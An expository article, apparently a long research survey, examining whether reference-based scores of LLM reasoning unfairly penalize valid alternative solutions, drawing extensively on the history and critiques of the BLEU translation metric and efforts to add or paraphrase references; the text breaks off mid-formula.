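# Do reference-based scores of AI reasoning penalize valid but unfamiliar solutions?

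## What it means to score reasoning against a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solve a math or science problem by writing a series of steps and then an answer. Researchers score this written reasoning to compare models and to train new ones. Many of these scores are *reference-based*, meaning that they compare the model's output with one or more *reference solutions*, which are worked solutions written or chosen in advance, usually by a person. A *reference-free* score uses only the problem and the output.

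Most problems have several correct solutions. A *solution path* is the sequence of steps a solution takes to its result, and a *valid alternative* is a correct solution whose path differs from the reference solution's. A low score for a correct solution is a *false rejection*, and a high score for an incorrect one is *false credit*. Both errors have been a problem in machine translation for over twenty years. A sentence has many good translations, but a score such as BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, compares a translation with only a few of them.

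Suppose a shop sold 48 lamps in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many it sold in all. Here are a reference solution and two solutions that a model might write:

- Reference: "Half of 48 is 24. 48 plus 24 is 72."
- Valid alternative: "48 times 1.5 is 72."
- Wrong near-copy: "Half of 48 is 24. 48 plus 24 is 62."

### Why people score the steps

The simplest score checks only the last number. This works on the lamp problem, where the valid alternative passes and the near-copy fails. But the same check gives full marks to "Half of 48 is 34. 48 plus 34 is 72," where two errors cancel. On hard problems, correct answers often come with invalid reasoning. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a figure from ProcessBench, a test set for tools that look for wrong steps. When solutions to its olympiad-level problems reached the correct answer,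 51.8% of them still contained invalid reasoning.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a wrong step. In *EngTrace*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models engineering problems and recomputed the calculations the models displayed. The share of a model's correct answers containing a calculation that did not follow from its own numbers ranged from 0.6% to 23.2%. Most such errors are small. When experts reviewed a separate set of 300 responses, 175 of the 178 wrong steps they found behind correct answers were calculation slips. Models also correct some of their own mistakes. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mapped how the steps in long solutions depend on one another and found that most erroneous steps are not used to derive the final answer.

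In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for a more serious fault, in which a model guesses, searches or extrapolates from a few cases at the step the problem is meant to test. Their detector, a panel of language models, flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model that wrote them. They treat these rates as lower bounds because the detector found only 61% of the cases that experts had confirmed. But their figures also imply that, on the 300 solutions experts labelled, about a third of the detector's flags fell on solutions the experts had passed.

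An example from Ren and colleagues shows how similar a "shortcut" can be to a valid alternative. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model estimated the size of the primes from the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues class this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem targets. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer correct, and the solution is mathematically valid. They also hold that a method is not a hack merely because it differs from the reference solution, but that distinction is evidently hard to apply in practice.

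Training is another reason to look at steps. An *outcome reward* is feedback on the final result only, while *process supervision* gives feedback on each step, often through a *process reward model*, which developers train to score individual steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) compares the two as ways of choosing training examples for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Flawed but successful solutions made up 19.8% of the preferred examples when selection used only the final answer, and 10.7% when it used a process reward model. Steps also carry information about failures. In Gull and colleagues' tests, wrong answers from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values, which a score based only on the last line ignores.

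So there are good reasons to score steps. The trouble starts when the standard for a good step is that it resembles somebody else's.

### Measuring resemblance

A simple measure of resemblance between two texts is the overlap ratio:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here *M* is the number of words in matching blocks and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. The factor of two counts each matched word once in each text, so identical texts score 1. According to its documentation, Python's widely available *difflib* module finds the blocks by taking the longest unbroken run that the two texts share, then repeating the search to the left and right of that run. (The order of the texts can change the result. Comparing "tide" with "diet" letter by letter gives 0.25, while comparing "diet" with "tide" gives 0.5.) *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses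 this ratio as a training reward for each step.

Ignoring punctuation, the near-copy and the reference each have ten words, and all but the last match. So *M* is 9, *T* is 20, and the overlap is 2 × 9 / 20 = 0.90.

The valid alternative has five words. Its longest shared run with the reference is "is 72", and the only other match is "48", to the left of that run. That makes *M* = 3 and *T* = 15, for an overlap of 2 × 3 / 15 = 0.40. The wrong solution's score is more than twice as high.

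Part of the gap comes from length alone. Even if all five words of the alternative had matched, it would have scored only 2 × 5 / 15, or 0.67. A solution half as long as the reference therefore cannot score as high as the near-copy, whatever it contains, even though good mathematicians look for shorter solutions.

### Four jobs for a reference

Word overlap is an extreme case because it ties the score to every word of the reference. Looser scores may require a solution to match the reference's final answer, its full sequence of steps, or a set of checkpoints, or a judge may use the reference as background.

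| What the reference supplies | Valid alternative | Wrong near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer (72) | full marks | no marks |
| The full path (by word overlap) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Checkpoints (24 and 72) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Context for a judge | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |

If a score depends only on the final answer, an unfamiliar method can't lower it. Correct solutions still sometimes lose credit because of how the answer is written. In one signal-processing problem from *EngTrace*, the expected answer was cos(15π*n*/8) and a model wrote cos(π*n*/8). These are the same sequence for whole numbers *n*, and both experts marked the answer correct, but the automatic check gave it only partial credit.

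Scores that fix the full solution path are the most prone to penalizing valid but unfamiliar solutions. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) presents StepSTEM, a benchmark of 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that combine text with images. It reports that the same model solution can score very differently against two valid references, and warns that using only one may unfairly penalize valid solutions. To address this, experts verify additional references that use different methods, and the score uses the best match. For a problem about the angular momentum of two rotating masses, one reference uses cross products for each mass, while another uses the inertia tensor, which summarizes how the mass is distributed around the axes. GPT-5.4 matched the cross-product reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the tensor reference, and both had the right answer. Additional references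 help only when someone has found the other method, and 211 of the 283 problems have a single reference.

The same benchmark shows how much a process score can diverge from correctness when the reference requires a particular path. Its references include image steps, but Gemini 3.1 Pro writes only text, and its process score averaged 42.86 out of 100 on problems it answered correctly. GPT-5.4 with an image generator averaged 68.81 on problems it got wrong. The penalty is deliberate because StepSTEM is designed to test reasoning with images, but these two averages don't rank how sound the reasoning was.

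Scoring by checkpoints is less strict. Gull and colleagues use "milestones", which are intermediate values from the reference solution that a model may state in any words and any order. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches. One question gives the velocity field of a fluid and asks for the vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at a certain point. The reference solution evaluates two derivatives at that point, −1.3 and 2.6, and subtracts to get 3.9. A model instead simplified the formula to 3*x* first and evaluated it once, getting 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. Its solution was correct and arguably neater, but it reached only one of the three milestones. Experts also reviewed milestones that an automatic judge had ruled missing, and in about a third of their readings, the model's route did not need the milestone.

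A checkpoint does harm only if some valid route avoids it. Every correct solution of the lamp problem must reach 72, but it need not pass through 24. *ClawProBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on workplace tasks, sets its requirements separately for each task. Process credit may depend on using certain tools or passing certain points in order, but never on following an identical sequence of actions. A *marking scheme*, a list of points to award or deduct for one problem, can act as a set of checkpoints or leave room for other methods, depending on how its author writes it.

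The reference solution's remaining job, the hardest to define, is to inform a judge, usually another language model, that then decides for itself. There is a good reason to provide one. Krumdick and colleagues, cited by Gull and colleagues, found that without a correct reference, model judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A judge with a reference can in principle recognize 48 times 1.5 as a valid method, but in practice much depends on its instructions. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) describes a set-up that allows alternative paths, yet its prompt tells the judge to study the reference "to understand the correct approach and solution", as if there were only one, and to rate each candidate relative to it. *RefGrader* (2025), a system for grading competition proofs, explicitly requires that alternatives not contradict key facts from the reference solution,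 and it gives no credit for an incomplete alternative to a main step.

A judge can also give too much credit to flawed reasoning that resembles the reference. *VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning, had language models rate how well two reasoning paths align, and found that the models often relied on superficial similarity and failed to penalize flawed logic.

### Wording, order and method

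Two correct solutions can differ in wording, order of steps, or method, and one of these differences may lower a score while another doesn't. The lamp problem gives a rough idea of how large the drops are.

If only the wording changes, to "Half of 48 equals 24. 48 and 24 make 72," the steps stay the same but the overlap with the reference falls to 0.70, well below the 0.90 of the wrong near-copy. There are decent remedies. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026), on training models to answer questions about medical images, turns each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the embeddings.

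If only the order changes, giving "48 plus 24 is 72. Half of 48 is 24.", the overlap is 0.50, because matching blocks must come in the same order in both texts and so only one of the two sentences can count. A strict reader might dislike this version because it uses 24 before saying where it comes from. Lee and Hockenmaier would call it incoherent, which they treat as a separate fault from invalidity. But many problems have independent parts that can be solved in any order, and some scores still require the reference's order. *SPEAR* (2026) rewards a model for the longest sequence of reasoning milestones that it shares, in order, with a teacher's solution, and gives the maximum only when the two sequences align completely. The reward ignores filler words, so it allows some variation in wording, but a different order lowers it.

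The valid alternative dropped to 0.40 because it used a different method. Comparing meanings does not help much with this, since "48 times 1.5" means something different from "half of 48 is 24". Accepting milestones in any order does not help either, as the vorticity example showed. Fixing the problem requires another reference, a judge who can follow the new argument, or a score that ignores the reasoning path.

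Method is therefore the difference that matters most, and the question to put to any of these scores is this: *among correct solutions to the same problem, does the score fall as the path moves away from the reference?*

The restriction to correct solutions is essential because a score can give right answers higher marks than wrong ones whether or not it is fair to unusual methods. Developers often defend a score by showing this gap, which usually exists. On StepSTEM, for example, GPT-5.4 with an image generator averaged 78.41 when its answer was right and 68.81 when it was wrong. A score that marks down every unusual method would still produce such a gap, as long as wrong solutions are even farther from the reference.

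The same caution applies to *meta-evaluation*, which tests a score by how well it agrees with expert human ratings. If most of the correct solutions in the sample take the usual route, a score can agree closely with the experts overall and still fail on the few that take another. A *learned metric*, a model trained to predict human quality ratings, can acquire the same weakness from its training examples. A direct test would take several expert-checked solutions to one problem, each using a different method, and score them against the same reference while keeping wording and length as similar as possible.

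## BLEU: scoring translations by shared word sequences

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU in 2002. The name is short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because they meant the score to stand in for human raters, who were slow and expensive. A program compares a translation system's output with human translations of the same text and returns a number between 0 and 1, which researchers often multiply by 100. BLEU became the standard score in machine translation, so researchers now have a long record of which translations it underrates and when that matters.

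### How the score works

BLEU counts *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, it takes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams in the output}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

BLEU counts an n-gram as a match at most as many times as it occurs in a reference. Without this rule, called clipping, an output of "the" repeated seven times would score 7/7 on single words against any reference containing "the". With clipping, it scores 2/7 if the reference contains "the" twice.

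The four shares are then combined with a penalty for short outputs:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the length of the output and *r* is the length of the reference. Without the brevity penalty *BP*, a system could get a perfect score by outputting only a two-word phrase that matches the reference. If the reference has seven words, the penalty multiplies the score of a two-word output by e^(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08. The rest of the formula is a geometric mean, so the whole score is zero if even one sequence length has no matches.

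Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to protect valid alternatives in two ways. It lets an n-gram match any of several reference translations, and it adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, so that bad luck with one sentence has little effect on the score. The first protection mostly fell out of use. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn noted in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that researchers in recent years had used BLEU with only a single reference.

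### Rejected, accepted, turned down

Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal on Monday". To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only one-word and two-word sequences, so the score is the square root of *p*₁ × *p*₂. None of the outputs is shorter than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty.

| Output | Single words | Word pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the committee accepted the proposal on Monday | 6/7 | 4/6 | 0.76 |
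| on Monday the panel turned down the plan | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0.27 |
| the panel turned down the plan on Monday | 4/8 | 1/7 | 0.27 |
| on Monday the committee rejected the proposal | 7/7 | 5/6 | 0.91 |

The first output reverses the meaning, yet it scores almost three times as high as the second, which is correct. The other two rows show that moving "on Monday" to the front lowers the score only slightly if the words stay the same, and moving it back doesn't raise the score of the version with different words. The correct translation's whole penalty therefore comes from its vocabulary. When all four sequence lengths are used, the wrong translation scores 0.49 and the correct one scores zero, because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

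Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, measured both kinds of error on large collections of sentences. They took pairs of sentences that share most of their words, some with the same meaning and some with the meaning changed, and scored one sentence of each pair against the other. A pair with the same meaning outscored a pair with changed meaning only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also used pairs of film and television subtitles that people had rated for similarity. Average BLEU was 9 out of 100 for pairs in the least similar quarter of the scale and 14 for clean paraphrases. Both tests are hard for BLEU, because the compilers of the first collection designed it to defeat word matching and short subtitles contain few four-word sequences to match. Ranum and colleagues were also promoting a rival score. Their main subject is sign language translation, where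 BLEU is still the standard score.

Human translations can also score below machine translations. WMT, the field's annual conference and competition, reported a comparison on its 2020 English-to-German test set, which had two ordinary human translations and a third whose writers had deliberately paraphrased to avoid the usual wording. With one ordinary translation as the reference, nine of the 14 machine systems scored above the other, and all 14 scored above the paraphrase. When the paraphrase became the reference, both ordinary translations scored above every machine system.

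### How much nonsense shares a score

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, published the best-known critique in 2006. They began with false credit. One of their examples is a machine translation about a prisoner calmly boarding a plane to Miami. It has 18 words and punctuation marks, and therefore 17 neighboring pairs. Ten of the pairs match a reference. Cutting the sentence at the seven that don't leaves eight pieces, and rearranging the pieces can't destroy a match, because every match of two or more words lies inside a piece. So there are at least

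$$(k-b)! = (18-10)! = 8! = 40{,}320$$

arrangements that score as well as the original, where *k* is the length and *b* the number of matching pairs. One of them begins "which will he was". For some sentences from a leading system of the time, the number exceeded 10⁷³. The words that match nothing are free as well, so "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" at no cost.

No real system produces such scrambles, and Callison-Burch and colleagues call the point theoretical. The number also shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. But the calculation still shows that BLEU tolerates the wrong kind of variation. It allows thousands of orderings that no reader would accept, yet gives no credit for "panel" in place of "committee" unless a reference uses it.

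### Systems of a different kind

Their practical evidence came from a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Two judges rated each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content it conveyed. The entry the judges ranked first came sixth out of seven on BLEU.

English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence, about an Iranian official's plan to boycott a conference, the edited version had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" for "meddling". The judges gave it 5 and 4 for adequacy. A competing system's version left out the boycott and got 3 and 2, yet the two versions had roughly the same number of matching n-grams.

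The other six entries were *phrase-based statistical systems*, which learn to translate short phrases from large collections of human translations. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings (R² = 0.87). With the edited entry included, it accounted for 14%.

The first test had only seven entries, and the outlier was partly human work. So Callison-Burch and colleagues ran a second test with Systran, a commercial system that translated using hand-written rules and dictionaries. They compared it with two statistical systems on French-to-English text from the European Parliament. One statistical system was trained on the full training set, and the other on only one sixty-fourth of it, which lowered its BLEU score to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score implied.

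One objection is that BLEU may have rewarded the statistical systems for knowing parliamentary vocabulary, which is arguably a real skill. They had learned from parliamentary proceedings, and the test came from the same proceedings. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) has data that bear on this. It reports on a competition with 14 teams, where the test material included newspaper editorials as well as parliamentary text. Here are two of the French-to-English entries. The adequacy ratings are relative to the average for the same sentences, so zero is average.

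| | Parliament: adequacy | Parliament: BLEU | Editorials: adequacy | Editorials: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rules) | −0.08 | 21.4 | +0.19 | 19.4 |
| University of Valencia (statistical) | −0.76 | 24.1 | −0.76 | 15.6 |

On parliamentary text, BLEU scored the Valencia system above Systran, although people had rated it much lower. On the editorials, where no system had the advantage of familiar jargon, BLEU ranked the two in the same order as people did. Systran came first in both BLEU and human ratings for translating the editorials from English to French. So the objection is partly correct, and a good share of Systran's penalty was for unfamiliar vocabulary. But some of the penalty remained on the editorials, where people rated Systran's French-to-English translations among the best from ten systems and BLEU ranked them ninth. Koehn and Monz suspected that BLEU was too sensitive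 to the exact choice of word, but said that this could not be the whole explanation.

The results make sense if a BLEU score has two parts, the quality *Q* of the translations and a deduction *D* for good wording that happens not to be in the reference. This is a simplification, but it gives the difference between systems A and B as

$$(Q_A - Q_B) - (D_A - D_B)$$

Two statistical systems that learned from the same texts make similar word choices, so their deductions are about equal and cancel when the scores are compared. The comparison then reflects quality, even if both scores are far too low. A comparison between a statistical system and one built on dictionaries is biased because their deductions differ. Developers had also set the internal weights of most statistical systems in the 2005 evaluation to maximize BLEU, which would have reduced those systems' deductions further.

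The same thing happened when large language models began to translate. *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023) found that scores based on word matching did not reflect the strong performance of OpenAI's GPT models, and attributed this to "lexical and reference bias". In legal translation, *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (2024) reported that automatic scores were higher for Google Translate, a conventional translation system, than for the language models. Professional translators, however, rated GPT-4 and Google Translate about equally for most of the languages tested.

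### Why the correlations looked so good

The usual defense of BLEU was its high correlation with human ratings. Mathur and colleagues showed that one very bad system can produce much of that correlation. Suppose ten systems are about equally good, BLEU orders them more or less at random, and an eleventh system produces gibberish. The eleventh will get by far the lowest human rating and BLEU score. A straight line from that point to the cluster of ten fits the data well, so the correlation is high, even though BLEU is no help in choosing among the ten usable systems.

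Their data came from the 2019 WMT competition, where raters scored translations from 0 to 100. They treated a system as an outlier if its human score *s* gave a value beyond ±2.5 on this measure:

$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}\,|s - \text{median}(s)|}$$

It resembles the usual count of standard deviations from the mean, but uses medians because an outlier barely moves them. Removing the outliers changed BLEU's correlation with the human scores as follows.

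| Translation | Systems (outliers) | All systems | Outliers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 22 (2) | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to Kazakh | 11 (2) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| English to Finnish | 12 (1) | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Gujarati to English | 11 (1) | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The effect is very small for Finnish and reversed for Gujarati, because most scores had overrated the one bad Gujarati system. The change was largest for YiSi-2, a score that compares the output directly with the source text. Its correlation for English to German fell from 0.92 to −0.01.

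Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, found a similar pattern with single passages. Specialists rated three language models' translations of the Greek physician Galen. For a drug manual, where dense terminology led to very poor translations of two of the ten passages, seven automatic scores, including BLEU, agreed moderately with the specialists' ratings. Among the high-quality translations, none of the seven distinguished better from worse.

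Mathur and colleagues found no consistent trend when they tested whether BLEU works for weak systems but fails for strong ones. Results for groups of four systems were very unstable. For German to English, BLEU scores agreed perfectly with human judgments of the systems ranked second to fifth, but completely contradicted them for the top four. Results from the seven entries of 2005 may also be unreliable because that group is small.

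They then compared pairs of systems, as researchers do when they use the score. Most papers at the time reported gains of one or two BLEU points. People judged gains of that size to be real improvements only about half the time. Even for gains of three to five points, people saw no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. The pattern was the same when they kept only neural systems submitted by researchers. So comparing similar systems removes a bias, but it doesn't make small score differences meaningful.

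### What BLEU was good for

BLEU still had advantages. It took little labor, and anyone could repeat the calculation. Koehn and Monz needed about 180 hours of volunteer labor to collect 300 to 400 ratings of each kind per system, and these were enough to separate only half of the pairs of systems. BLEU covered all 3,064 test sentences and separated three quarters of the pairs, though some of those clear separations were in the wrong order, as with Systran. A developer trying several changes a week could not have relied on human ratings alone.

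Callison-Burch and colleagues still approved of BLEU for following broad changes to one system, comparing systems that use similar methods, and tuning a system's settings until a better metric came along. Reiter reached a similar conclusion in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), which collected 284 correlations from 34 papers. Most of the correlations for whole translation systems were 0.70 or higher, which he considered good enough for sorting promising ideas from bad ones during development. The evidence did not support using BLEU to judge single texts or as the main evidence for a scientific claim. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) defends BLEU as a good detector of poor translations and large improvements, with a long historical record for comparison.

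Reiter's most worrying result was how much the correlations varied. For news translated from English to German, the correlation was −0.43 in the 2009 WMT competition, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. Mathur and colleagues suggest that strong rule-based systems, most of which had gone by 2016, explain the low values up to 2012. That fits the argument about systems of different kinds, but it doesn't obviously explain 2014. Reiter could not test the idea because many papers didn't specify the kinds of system compared.

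### From translations to solutions

Deductions should also cancel in reasoning scores when two models learned from similar worked solutions, because a score that penalizes unusual methods will mark both down by similar amounts. But a model that developed its own methods, for example by training on final answers alone, would be marked down more, as Systran was. A validation study that tested only similar models would not reveal this problem, and one that included a very weak model could make the score look better than it is.

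BLEU works best as an average over thousands of sentences, where one odd word choice matters little. Reasoning scores also lack some of this protection, because a competition grader marks a single proof and process supervision gives feedback on a single step. Even in translation, Reiter found that BLEU correlated poorly with human judgments of individual texts.

The largest difference is that valid translations of a sentence share its meaning. "The panel turned down the plan" and "the committee rejected the proposal" have almost no content words in common, but they report the same event. A score based on meaning could match them piece by piece, which is what *learned metrics* attempt. The penalty in translation therefore comes largely from failing to recognize paraphrases.

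A mathematical problem constrains its solution much less. Take the claim that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. One proof factors the expression into *n*(*n* + 1), which is even because one of two consecutive numbers must be even. Another uses the fact that a number and its square are either both odd or both even, so their sum is even. Both proofs are complete, and they share no intermediate statement. Comparing meanings would fix much of BLEU's trouble with "turned down" but, as with the lamp problem, would not help here.

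However, a reader can check each step of the second proof without having seen the first, whereas checking a translation requires knowing the source language or having another translation to compare it with. This may be one reason references are still useful for evaluating translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that established reference-based scores still outperformed large language models at rating individual passages.

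## Adding and rewriting reference translations

If BLEU penalizes good translations because it compares them with only one of many valid versions, the obvious solution is to add more references. BLEU's designers planned for this. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, illustrate how much a single reference leaves out. They scored one machine translation of the headline "Three Scottish students named among Europe's best" against 13 good Czech references. The translation scored 100 against one reference and 10 against another. The score was lowest against the best human translation, which rearranged the sentence to say roughly that Europe's elite now includes three Scottish students.

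### Writing down every translation

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) argued that scores like BLEU were sound and failed only because there were too few references, so they built a tool for recording nearly every correct translation of a sentence.

Annotators begin with short phrases and combine them. For the Spanish "el primer ministro italiano Silvio Berlusconi", an annotator might list five terms for the office, such as "prime minister" and "premier", and two forms of the name. "The Italian premier" can also be "the premier of Italy", and there are three ways to arrange the name and the title. The choices multiply, so these six Spanish words already have

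$$5 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 60$$

English versions. The tool stores the choices as a network in which every path from start to finish is one translation.

Dreyer and Marcu's annotators did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, which averaged 24 words. One annotator's network typically held more than a million translations, and the combined networks of all the annotators typically held over 20 billion. The HyTER score finds the translation *y* in the network that the output could become with the fewest edits, and divides the number of edits by its length:

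$$\text{HyTER} = \frac{\text{edits needed to turn the output into } y}{\text{number of words in } y}$$

A perfect translation should therefore score zero, however unusual its wording. To test this, Dreyer and Marcu compared several scores with the number of edits trained people made to correct each output. The table shows the correlations for single sentences and for documents of 64 sentences.

| Score | Arabic, single | Chinese, single | Arabic, 64 | Chinese, 64 |
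|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| BLEU, four references | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| HyTER | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For single sentences, the networks of billions of references worked much better than one reference. Using four ordinary translations with BLEU achieved more than half of that gain for Chinese and slightly more than all of it for Arabic. When scoring 64 sentences together, one reference worked as well as billions. The test may also favor HyTER a little, because HyTER scores and the human repairs are both measured in edits.

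Even billions of versions did not cover every translation. Dreyer and Marcu found that to match a version in their sets, translations that other people had written independently needed edits amounting to 19% of their length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. Only about half of these edits were trivial, such as an optional "the". Bojar, Macháček and colleagues (2013), in *Scratching the Surface of Possible Translations*, built similar sets for Czech, with tens or hundreds of thousands of versions per sentence. When two translators worked on the same sentence, their sets overlapped by only 4.4% on average.

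The other problem is the time annotation takes. Each annotator needed two hours or more per sentence, and Dreyer and Marcu recommend two or three annotators. At that rate, a typical WMT test set of 2,000 sentences would take at least 8,000 hours. Bojar and colleagues covered only 50 sentences. With up to 50,000 references per sentence, BLEU's correlation with human rankings of systems rose from 0.47 to 0.78, and most of the gain came from the first 5,000 references. Using one ordinary reference for each of 3,003 sentences gave a correlation of 0.69. Bojar and colleagues estimate that either approach takes about 200 hours.

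### References from a paraphrasing program

It is cheaper to have a program write the extra references. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on translations into English from seven languages. With the usual single reference, BLEU's average correlation with human ratings of whole systems was 0.905. Adding five paraphrases raised it to 0.929 at most, and adding ten or twenty did no better. The translations and ratings came from the 2019 WMT competition, where the best metrics had an average correlation of 0.985.

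The most useful of these paraphrases came from a program that picked its words partly at random. They were the most varied but also the least faithful. Human raters gave them 85 out of 100 for preserving the meaning, compared with 92 for paraphrases from a more conservative program, so the added variety evidently made up for some loss of accuracy.

Bawden and colleagues also looked for phrases that most of the better systems had used but the reference lacked, and had a program write paraphrases containing them. These paraphrases were much less varied than the others, yet they raised the correlation to 0.930. Nobody could use this method in a real evaluation, because it requires knowing in advance which systems are better. But the result suggests that a new reference helps when it covers something systems write, and that much of the variety in the other paraphrases did not help.

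Extra references also match bad translations. Bawden and colleagues had people write five paraphrases of each of 500 references, varying them as much as possible. They then checked whether BLEU agreed with human raters about which of two translations was better. Adding the human paraphrases corrected BLEU's choice in 8.30% of the pairs but made a correct choice wrong in 6.46%.

### Rewriting the reference

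In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) instead attributed the problem mainly to the style of the references.

Human translators tend to work through a sentence phrase by phrase, so their translations keep traces of the source language's word order and structure. They also often simplify. Linguists call the resulting style *translationese*. One example from Freitag and colleagues is the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation follows it closely and means "The bells of St. Martin fall silent, as churches in Harlem have problems". A paraphrase restructures the sentence so that the problems in Harlem's churches silence the bells. Both are correct, but a system that translates phrase by phrase will match the ordinary version far more often.

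Freitag and colleagues used 22 English-to-German systems from the 2019 WMT competition, with a test set of 1,997 sentences. They bought a second professional translation of the whole set, then had other linguists paraphrase both references. In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed little and the scores hardly moved, so the final instructions were to paraphrase "as much as possible", with new sentence structures and as many synonyms as they could find.

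To compare references, they used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every pair of systems:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order as human ratings} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

They also had people rate how adequately each reference conveyed the English, from 0 to 100.

| Reference used for BLEU | Adequacy | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 0.72 |
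| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Both translations together | | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | | 0.79 |
| All four together | | 0.75 |
| Best-rated of the four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |

The paraphrase of the original was less adequate as a translation than the original but worked better as a reference. Choosing the best-rated version of every sentence raised adequacy to 95.3 but produced a reference no better than that paraphrase, so the most adequate translation isn't necessarily the best reference. Freitag and colleagues point out that the human adequacy ratings may also be slightly unfair to unfamiliar wording, because a translation that follows the source is easier to check than one that rearranges it.

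The gain from 0.72 to 0.79 amounts to only about eight more pairs of systems ranked correctly. Twenty-two systems make 231 pairs, and if there are no ties, scoring with the original reference orders about 199 of them correctly and scoring with its paraphrase about 207. Eight pairs would not be very convincing on their own, but paraphrasing the references in the 2018 test set raised the correlation from 0.75 to 0.91, and on the 2019 data the paraphrase also improved four of the five other scores that Freitag and colleagues tried.

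The difference was clearer among the top seven systems. Facebook's had the highest human rating, but BLEU ranked it sixth of the seven with the original reference and first with the paraphrase. Of the 21 pairs these systems make, BLEU put 12 in the right order with the original reference, eight in the wrong order, and tied one. With the paraphrase, it put 19 in the right order and tied the other two. Some of the margins were tiny, since the scores with the paraphrase ranged only from 13.3 to 15.1.

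Freitag and colleagues then tested three of their own systems. The first was trained only on human translations. The second used *back-translation*, in which developers machine-translate German text into English and train the system to recover the German, so that it learns from sentences originally written in German. The third passed its output through a model that rewrites translations to sound more natural.

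| System | Human rating | BLEU, original reference | BLEU, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translations only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic rewriting | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

With the original reference, the system that people rated worst got the highest score by a clear margin. Scoring against the paraphrased reference put the systems in the same order as the human ratings, though only by a few tenths of a point. Freitag and colleagues ask whether researchers have discarded methods that improved translation because those methods scored poorly against standard references.

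A follow-up study, *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2020), suggests that standard references have probably misled developers. It compared two English-to-German systems, one developed by keeping whatever raised BLEU on standard references and the other by keeping whatever raised it on paraphrased references. The second system scored 5.2 points lower on standard references, which would normally have led developers to reject it, but professional linguists rated it higher, at 4.72 against 4.27 on a scale that ran up to 6. The two development sets also differed in content, so the references may not explain the entire gap. Standard references can also mislead developers about individual design choices. For example, combining the predictions of four models raised the standard score by up to 1.9 points but lowered the paraphrase score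 by 0.3, probably because it favors wording on which all the models agree.

### Why four references did no better than one

It seems odd that a paraphrase worked well alone and added nothing to the original and the second translation. The reason lies in how BLEU pools references. If *S* is the set of word sequences in an output that match the standard references, and *P* is the set that match the paraphrases, the pooled count is

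$$|S \cup P| = |S| + |P \setminus S|$$

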